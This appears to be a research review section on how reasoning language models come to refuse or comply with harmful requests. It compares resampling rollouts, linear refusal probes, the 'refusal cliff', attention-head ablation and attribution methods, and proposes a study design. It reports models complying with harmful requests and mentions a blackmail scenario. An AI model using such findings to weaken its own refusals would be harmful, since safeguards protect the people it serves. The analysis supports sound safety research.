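In *Forking Fast*, published in August 2026, Bigelow and colleagues asked which features of an outcome curve remain when the samples are large. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The agent resampled answers to 100 multiple-choice exam questions in two 8-billion-parameter models, at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At each position, it drew 200 continuations for every next token with a probability of at least 5%. The full dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens.

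For two questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 continuations, divided them into separate subsets of equal size, and measured how far apart the resulting curves were. If the differences come only from independent random draws, they should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the subset size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49. The size of the differences was also within 2% of that expected from multinomial sampling, the many-outcome version of repeated coin flips.

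Independent continuations from a fixed prefix have to behave this way, so the match mainly confirms that the sampling and scoring added no other source of variation. The curves also became smooth, which is a finding about the models. Most of the small movements visible with 20 or 30 continuations disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. For these questions, most tokens and sentences had almost no individual effect.

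That smoothness allows savings, because neighboring positions with nearly the same true distribution can share their samples. The paper's smoothing method has three stages:

1. Search the noisy curve for abrupt changes and divide it into segments at those points.
2. Within each segment, combine the answer counts from neighboring positions, giving nearer positions more weight.
3. Choose the settings for both stages by cross-validation, which fits the curve on most of the samples and checks it against the rest.

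The table shows how many times as many raw samples would give the same average accuracy.

| Samples per position | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

By this measure, 30 smoothed samples per sentence are equivalent to about 93 raw ones. Combining smoothing with wider spacing cut the total budget to one eighth with only a small increase in error. With 30 samples per position, however, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 when sampling every fourth token to 0.16 when sampling every sixteenth. Even wider spacing made little further difference because the method had already missed the fork.

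Smoothing helps least around large forks, which matter most in a study of refusal. It improved accuracy around forks of at least 0.10, but a planned test found no advantage at 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw data. The results for the two larger sizes come from only 35 and 21 questions. Smoothing is therefore useful for showing that a stretch of a trace is flat, but measurements of the sentence that ended the uncertainty should use raw, fresh rollouts.

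The method's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. Its 90% credible intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, but they did so only 48% to 64% of the time on the two questions used for development. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the smoothed curve without the intervals.

It is not known whether refusal curves are as smooth, because all the questions were multiple-choice. Continuations were also capped at 400 tokens in one model and 1,536 in the other. In one example from the reasoning model, the fork was the point where continuations stopped producing an answer. A refusal study could mistake a similar point for a decision if long, compliant traces hit the token limit, so unfinished rollouts need their own category.

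### Another trace and another prompt

A sentence's position in one trace has no exact counterpart in another, except at the start, where every trace continues from the same prompt. At any given position, the model also seldom writes a sentence that causes a steep drop from a high level. Researchers therefore have to look for similar sentences elsewhere and test whether they have similar effects.

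Even the broad outline of a trace varies from run to run. Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, and only 15% to 34% of the traces, depending on the model, switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. They didn't test whether the same switch recurred in other traces for the same prompt.

The résumé study by Macar and colleagues comes closest, since it pooled similar sentences across many traces. But with one rollout per prefix, an average effect of zero could mean that this kind of sentence never matters, or that it helps in half the traces and hurts in the other half. Given many traces, two rollouts per prefix would be enough to distinguish these cases. Researchers could estimate each jump twice from separate rollouts, multiply the two estimates, and average the products across traces, as in the noise correction. The average would be near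 zero if the sentences never matter and positive if their effects cancel out.

Across prompts, researchers can compare only kinds of sentences, since a remark about one request rarely makes sense in response to another. The best evidence again comes from the résumés, where one kind of reminder favored the applicant in all eight cases. No comparable result exists for refusal, except that it tends to follow openings that mention a requester.

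More rollouts cannot make up for too few prompts or traces. Ko and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling the responses and then the rollouts within each response. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the interval for the effect of deleting a cliff token was 27 percentage points wide, based on 21 responses with 64 rollouts before and 64 after each token. Sampling error in the rollouts alone would produce an interval of at most about 7 points, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between responses. The mathematical study by Bogdan and colleagues has the same limitation, since it covers only ten problems.

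### Another model

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their main experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, keeping the problems, sampling settings and number of rollouts the same. The new model's curves had similar spikes and dips, and the ranking of sentence categories stayed the same.

The experiment repeated the result for categories of sentences, not for individual sentences. Each model wrote its own traces, so the experiment could not show whether a sentence that was important in one model was also important in the other. Both models also learned from DeepSeek-R1's output and may have inherited the same habits. The test of opening sentences in two distilled models is stronger evidence because it used identical text, but those models were also distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

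Ko and colleagues compared more varied models, and the mix of cliff types differed between them. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of cliffs that are sampled-off, meaning the sampled token was not the most probable one. This share excludes deterministic cliffs because they are probably sampling errors.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Sampled-off share without deterministic cliffs |
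|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 34% | 18% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 42% | 28% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 53% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 25% | 55% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 29% | 62% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 30% | 21% | 42% |

The paper reports that sampled-off cliffs become less common as models get larger. Without the deterministic cliffs, that trend disappears in the Llama family and nearly disappears in Qwen3. The difference between families remains, but some uncertain cliffs are presumably noise too, and removing them would narrow the difference.

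Sampling settings could explain part of the difference. Ko and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, which limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability for Qwen3 and 90% for Llama. This gave the Qwen3 models fewer chances to write an unlikely token. Sampled-off tokens made up 3.1% of all tokens in Qwen3-8B and 4.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. That gap is too small to explain a threefold difference among cliffs, but the stricter setting may also have removed the most damaging tokens.

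Researchers can test how the same sentences affect different models by moving text from one model's trace to another model, but the result depends on how much of the trace they move. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) had models continue from successively longer parts of another model's trace. Complete traces often transferred well. Results from the shorter prefixes showed that a trace could help by containing the answer, by supporting further reasoning, or in ways that depended on the task and the receiving model's ability. A complete trace that ends with a decision to refuse would probably make almost any model refuse, so a useful test would have to cut the trace off before the decision is stated.

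### Choices that change the scores

Studies have used different temperatures. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled GPT-OSS-20B at 0.6, Ri and colleagues used its default of 1.0, and Macar and colleagues used 0.7 for the blackmail scenario. Temperature can change both the compliance probability at a prefix and the size of the next jump. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a way to preserve refusals at high temperatures. The system first generates the model's most likely tokens, and if these match a refusal opening on a stored list, it returns the refusal instead of sampling. This is useful only if high-temperature sampling sometimes loses a refusal that the model would otherwise give.

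The no-drift property holds only if the base trace uses the same sampling settings as the rollouts. In both of their papers, Bigelow and colleagues instead chose the most likely token at every step of the base trace. This is a reasonable way to study one typical response, but it rules out the variance calculation.

The rule for splitting a trace into sentences also changes the ranking. If a sentence with a jump of −0.6 contains two clauses with jumps of −0.3 each, a finer split turns one decisive sentence into two moderate ones. The choice of split can change the share of the sum of squared jumps that comes from the largest jumps, even though the expected sum over a whole trace is the same under any split that depends only on the text so far. A claim that "two sentences" account for most of the variance therefore has to specify how long those sentences are.

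The similarity cutoff used to calculate counterfactual importance also varies. *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* used different embedding models and datasets, so the same pair of sentences could count as different in one study and equivalent in the other.

Judges make errors that more rollouts cannot remove. Suppose a judge labels every hedged answer as a refusal, and one sentence makes the model switch from direct answers to hedged ones. The measured compliance probability will fall at that sentence in every repetition, though the model never refused. A majority vote among four classifiers, as in the study by Ri and colleagues, reduces the influence of any single judge. It doesn't help when all four make the same mistake, so people should also check a sample of answers from before and after each large change in the score.

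### A study that would answer all four questions

The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol. It uses the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied and assumes about 30 cut points per trace, grouping sentences in longer traces.

| Stage, for each model | Work | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,000 prompts, 20 complete runs each | 20,000 |
| Scan | 40 prompts, 5 new traces each, 30 cuts per trace, 20 rollouts per cut | 120,000 |
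| New rollouts | 3 sentences in each of the 200 traces, 100 rollouts before and 100 after | 120,000 |
| Other traces | 100 new traces per prompt, then 5 matching sentences per prompt with 100 rollouts before and 100 after | 44,000 |
| Other models | 40 sentences in each of 3 other models, 100 rollouts before and 100 after | 24,000 |
| Temperature | The same 40 sentences at a second temperature, 100 rollouts before and 100 after | 8,000 |
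| Total | | 336,000 |

The screening stage finds borderline prompts, for which 25% to 75% of runs comply. Researchers then discard those runs, draw new traces and keep all of them regardless of outcome. At least half of a model's 40 prompts should also be borderline for another model. Otherwise a difference between the two models could come from their different prompts, as it could in the comparison between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

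At 20 rollouts per cut, the scan is too noisy to judge single sentences. It serves to pick out candidate sentences and to estimate the average sum of squared jumps. With the noise correction, the sampling error in that average would be only about 0.02 over 200 traces. The scan would nearly always detect a jump of 0.6 but would miss many jumps of 0.3.

Researchers run new rollouts for the two sentences with the largest jumps in each trace and for one sentence chosen at random. Comparing the new scores with those from the original scan shows how much of the top sentences' scores was due to luck, and the random sentences serve as a baseline. To estimate the share of the outcome's variance that the top two sentences account for, researchers square their new jumps, correct for noise and divide by the total variance. The average share is a lower limit because the scan will miss some important sentences.

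In the next stage, researchers take the sentence with the largest confirmed jump for each prompt and search 100 new traces for sentences with the same content. People should check the matches, because near-paraphrases can have opposite effects on refusal. Researchers must choose traces by whether they contain a match, regardless of how they end. If too few contain one, that result shows how rarely the sentence recurs.

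Testing whether the results hold on other prompts requires no additional rollouts. Researchers use 20 of the prompts to describe the kinds of sentences that raise or lower compliance, such as recalling a rule or supposing a harmless purpose. They fix these descriptions and the predicted directions before looking at the other 20 prompts, then average the jumps from the scan for each kind of sentence. Confidence intervals should resample whole prompts, because the five traces for each prompt are not independent.

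To test other models, the researchers give them the trace up to each of the 40 sentences, both with and without that sentence. They also record how likely each model was to write the sentence, because a weak effect may only mean that the text was unnatural for that model. They then compare traces that the models wrote themselves, by kind of sentence, to see whether the models reach refusals in similar ways.

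The whole study would take about 1.34 million rollouts averaging 800 tokens each, or about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 1.77 billion in *Forking Fast*. Researchers can compare judges, sentence splits and similarity cutoffs on the stored rollouts, but they should choose the main version of each before the scan begins. Otherwise they could try many combinations and report the one with the sharpest jumps.

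## When attention and internal probes point elsewhere

Rollouts record only which answers follow from a given text. Researchers can also look inside the model for the point where it shifts from refusal to compliance. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this for several models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and found the shift at the end of the trace, whereas resampling had often placed it in the first sentence.

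### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues used a linear probe. At every token, each layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{refusal score} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and σ is the logistic function. Training the probe changes only *w* and *b*, not the model.

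The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples of refusals and non-refusals. The refusals were replies to harmful requests, with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" in the first 32 tokens of the reply. The non-refusals were ordinary answers to harmless chat prompts. For each example, the probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the final token of the markers that close the trace. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

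Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the prompt and trace. On harmful requests in poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose gradually to a high plateau, then fell abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. They call this fall the refusal cliff, which is unrelated to cliff tokens. The plateau was about as high as in better aligned models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and other well-aligned models had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

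Two experiments suggest that processing near the end of the trace affects the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and refusals increased. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the researchers identified some that lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The researchers warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse, and a collapsed answer would also count as harmless.

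Yin and colleagues used the size of the cliff to select safety training data. They ranked 40,000 training examples by how far the score fell from plateau to end, and fine-tuned on the top 700. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the rate of harmful answers on the JailbreakBench benchmark fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. They did not test 700 randomly chosen examples as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking.

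### Different prompts

The two studies may conflict because they used different prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected borderline prompts whose traces split almost evenly between refusal and compliance, while Yin and colleagues used collections of harmful requests without that filter. If the model answers a request in every run, the compliance probability is 1 from the start, so no sentence has a jump. A probe could still find a plateau and a cliff in every trace, even though the outcome was never in doubt.

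Prompt difficulty doesn't resolve the conflict, though. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how early DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on answers to multiple-choice questions. It compared a probe, forced answers from cut traces, and a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named the answer if the text had indicated one. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions.

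A plainly harmful request is in some ways like an easy question. If refusals follow the same pattern, models should decide on plainly harmful requests earlier than on borderline ones. But the early result comes from borderline prompts and the late result from a set with many plainly harmful requests, so the difference in prompts makes it less plausible that the decision really comes late.

### Harm or refusal

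A better explanation may be that the probe detected whether the request was harmful, rather than whether a refusal was coming. In its training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every non-refusal followed a harmless one, so a probe that detected only harmfulness would have classified the examples just as well.

| Request and outcome | Score if the probe detects harm | Score if the probe detects refusal | In the training data |
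|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | High | High | Yes |
| Harmless, answered | Low | Low | Yes |
| Harmful, answered | High | Low | No |
| Harmless, refused | Low | High | No |

The cliff occurs in the third case. During the reasoning, a high score may mean only that the model recognizes the request as harmful. Yin and colleagues take the plateau as a sign of this recognition, but they also call it an intention to refuse. The fall at the end must reflect something else, because the request is as harmful as before. The researchers trained the probe only at the closing tokens, so the score may mostly track harm during the reasoning and the upcoming answer at the end. This would also explain why well-aligned models have no cliff. They recognize the harm and then refuse, so both signals are high.

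In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) say that refusal in reasoning models depends on both internal states and the written trace. They also cite evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would avoid most of this problem. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained such probes on five models to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each sentence, whether the final response would be safe. In one of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the activations had no clear advantage over the text of the trace. The probe's F1 score was 58%, compared with 52% for the best text-only classifier and 26% for random guessing, but a text-only classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 61% to the probe's 54%.

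Chan and colleagues also tested early prediction in s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1. The F1 score rose steadily from about 50% before any reasoning to between 75% and 80% at the end of the trace. This suggests information about the outcome builds up along the trace. As with GPT-OSS-20B's curve, however, a gradual average can hide abrupt changes in individual traces. The researchers also caution that the link between activations and outcomes may be correlational, not causal.

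### Reading a single token

A separate problem with applying a probe in the middle of a trace is that the hidden states distinguish refusal from compliance less clearly there than at either end. Ri and colleagues measured this at 100 points along traces that ended in refusal or compliance, dividing the squared distance between the two groups' average hidden states by the spread within the groups. In all four of their models, this ratio was high at the first token, low through the body of the trace and high again at the end, a pattern they call the refusal valley. Probes trained at 20 points along the prompt were weak until the last few positions, so a usable signal forms just before the trace begins.

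The valley supports the idea that the plateau reflects harm. Refused and answered traces were compared within the harmful set or within the harmless set, so if the middle of a trace mainly represents how harmful the request is, the two groups should look much alike there. But the valley could also result from the choice of tokens. The first and last tokens are similar in most traces, while a token halfway through could be almost any word. That variety increases the spread within each group and lowers the ratio, even if the model holds the same information about the outcome.

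Boppana and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation. Linear probes on single tokens predicted the model's answer at near-chance accuracy in every layer and at every position. Attention probes, which combine earlier tokens using learned weights, succeeded, so the answer was available from the trace as a whole but not reliably from any one token. Refusal may be easier to detect than one of four answer choices, but Yin and colleagues' probe also uses single tokens and was trained at only one position. Its scores at the closing tokens are therefore more trustworthy than those along the plateau.

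### A change that is predictable in advance

An outcome can also become predictable long before the internal signal for it changes. Suppose a trace opens with a sentence after which 98% of rollouts comply. The model may spend the next 30 sentences discussing a harmful topic, with a high refusal score throughout, and switch to answering only at the closing tokens. Both measurements would be correct, even though the outcome curve would jump at the opening sentence and the refusal score would fall at the end.

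Under the averaging rule, a nearly certain token can barely change the compliance probability. The closing tokens are a fixed sequence, so once the model starts writing them, each remaining token is nearly certain. The choice to stop reasoning is less certain and could change the probability more. If the score falls during the fixed tokens, the outcome was either decided before them or is not decided until the answer begins.

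If the refusal score were an accurate probability of refusal, it would also have the no-drift property, which provides another check. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on JailbreakBench, the average score would stay near 0.68 from beginning to end if we count every harmless answer as a refusal, as Yin and colleagues do. A score that regularly starts high and then falls cannot be an accurate probability at both points. This check does not apply to a plot that includes only traces with harmful answers, because even accurate probabilities would drift toward compliance in those traces.

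The experiment on attention heads is still relevant, because a step can be necessary for the outcome and still be completely predictable, like the sentence stating the fraud rule in the earlier example. Switching off the heads tests whether the model needs that step to comply, whereas rollouts show when compliance became likely. The experiment with shortened reasoning is also consistent with the rollouts, because it forced the model to answer early, and a model that would almost certainly comply if allowed to finish may still refuse when stopped halfway.

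### A test on the same traces

Neither group applied both methods to the same traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues' borderline prompts would suit a combined test because each prompt has some traces that end in refusal and others that end in compliance, so the request is equally harmful in both. Researchers could draw 100 full rollouts after each sentence and just before and after the closing tokens, and record the refusal score at the same points. The middle of the traces that end in compliance would be the most informative.

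| Rollouts from the middle of compliant traces | Refusal score at that point | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all comply | High, as in refused traces of the same prompt | The outcome settles early, and the score tracks harm until the end |
| Nearly all comply | Already lower than in refused traces | The probe and the rollouts agree, and these prompts have no cliff |
| Many still refuse | High, as in refused traces | The outcome settles late |

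A second probe, trained at every position on harmful prompts with both outcomes, would show whether the first probe failed only because of its training data. The researchers would have to test it on prompts outside its training set, because otherwise it could succeed by memorizing which requests the model tends to refuse.

The test should also include well-aligned models on harder prompts. Phi-4-Reasoning had no cliff in Yin and colleagues' study, but it complied with nearly half of the harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used. If the cliff is a sign of answering a request despite recognizing its harm, it should also appear in the traces where Phi-4-Reasoning complied. If it doesn't, the model may not have recognized the harm, or the cliff may depend on how a model was trained.

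### Attention between sentences

For 20 mathematics traces, Bogdan and colleagues compared internal measurements with the counterfactual importance they had measured by resampling. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much of that token's information the head passes on. The researchers averaged these weights over pairs of sentences at least four apart and looked for heads that concentrated on a few earlier sentences. They named these receiver heads.

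Receiver heads gave the most attention to sentences for planning, backtracking or checking earlier work, and little to calculations. Ranking the categories by counterfactual importance gives a similar order, but the agreement on individual sentences was weak. The rank correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling, averaged 0.22, so one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace also affects its attention score.

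High attention does not prove that a sentence has an effect, so the researchers also blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, without changing the text, and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed in each later sentence. The results correlated with the sentence-to-sentence scores from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34. Sampling noise lowers these figures somewhat. If half the variance in the resampling scores were noise, for example, the correlation without it would be about 0.28 instead of 0.20.

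The two methods could disagree even without noise, because suppression measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. In the earlier fraud example, a plan to check the rules (A) led to a sentence applying the rule (B). A raised the chance of B by 0.80, and B raised the chance of refusal by 0.84. If A acts only through B, its total effect on refusal is 0.80 × 0.84, or about 0.67, which matches its counterfactual difference.

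Suppressing A in the finished trace would leave B in place. The model could still use B, so it would refuse about as often as before, and A's direct effect would be close to zero. Conversely, suppressing B could have a large effect even though its jump is small. Nearby sentences may have had the higher correlation because there are fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects.

Suppression also puts the model in an unnatural situation, where a sentence is in the text but the model can't access it. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation. Rollouts avoid this problem because the model continues from ordinary text.

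### Attribution without rollouts

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, a faster method. It estimates how much each step in one finished trace depends on the steps before it, without generating new text.

1. Divide the prompt, trace and answer into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit and run the model once over the remaining text.
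3. Record the average log probability that the model assigns to the tokens of each later unit.
4. Repeat for every unit, then fit a linear model to the results.

For a later unit *t*, the linear model is

$$\text{average log probability of } t = \gamma_t + \sum_{s} \beta_{s,t}\, I_s$$

where $I_s$ is 1 if the earlier unit *s* is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient $\beta_{s,t}$ is the importance of *s* for *t*. When the researcher removes one unit at a time and adds no penalty term to the fit, the coefficient is simply the drop in average log probability caused by removing *s*. If removal lowers it from −0.5 to −1.7, the coefficient is 1.2, which means that *s* made each token of *t* about 3.3 times as likely on average.

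For a trace of 144 sentences and a five-sentence prompt, this takes about 150 runs over existing text, while resampling takes about 14,400 rollouts. Wei and colleagues criticize resampling for needing this much compute, and Boppana and colleagues say the compute could be prohibitive for very large models and long traces. Wei and colleagues also object that resampling is less local, because it describes the range of traces a model might write, while a user may want to know why a particular step appears in the trace they are reading.

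The evaluation of AttriCoT removed up to 20% of the earlier units, choosing those the method ranked highest, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit fell. On grade-school math problems, the total fall was 3% to 19% greater than with the better version of Bogdan and colleagues' suppression method, depending on the model. AttriCoT also did better in nearly all of the comparisons on four other datasets. However, this test favors AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity the method estimates. It also left out resampling, so it doesn't show that AttriCoT is better at finding the sentences that decide an outcome.

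The main argument for resampling is that only rollouts measure a sentence's effect on the final outcome, including effects that pass through later text. AttriCoT keeps that later text fixed. Suppose a model starts its trace by noting that someone is asking for help with fraud, then cites a rule and refuses. Removing the opening leaves the rule and the decision to decline in place, so the refusal remains likely and the opening gets a low score. But in rollouts with a different opening, the model might never reach the rule.

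Log probability is also a poor measure of refusal because it depends on exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model switch from "I can't help with that" to "I'm unable to assist", the log probability of the original answer falls even though the model still refuses. AttriCoT could help choose which sentences to resample, but researchers would need to resample the opening sentence whatever its score, because it may affect refusal only by changing what the model writes next.
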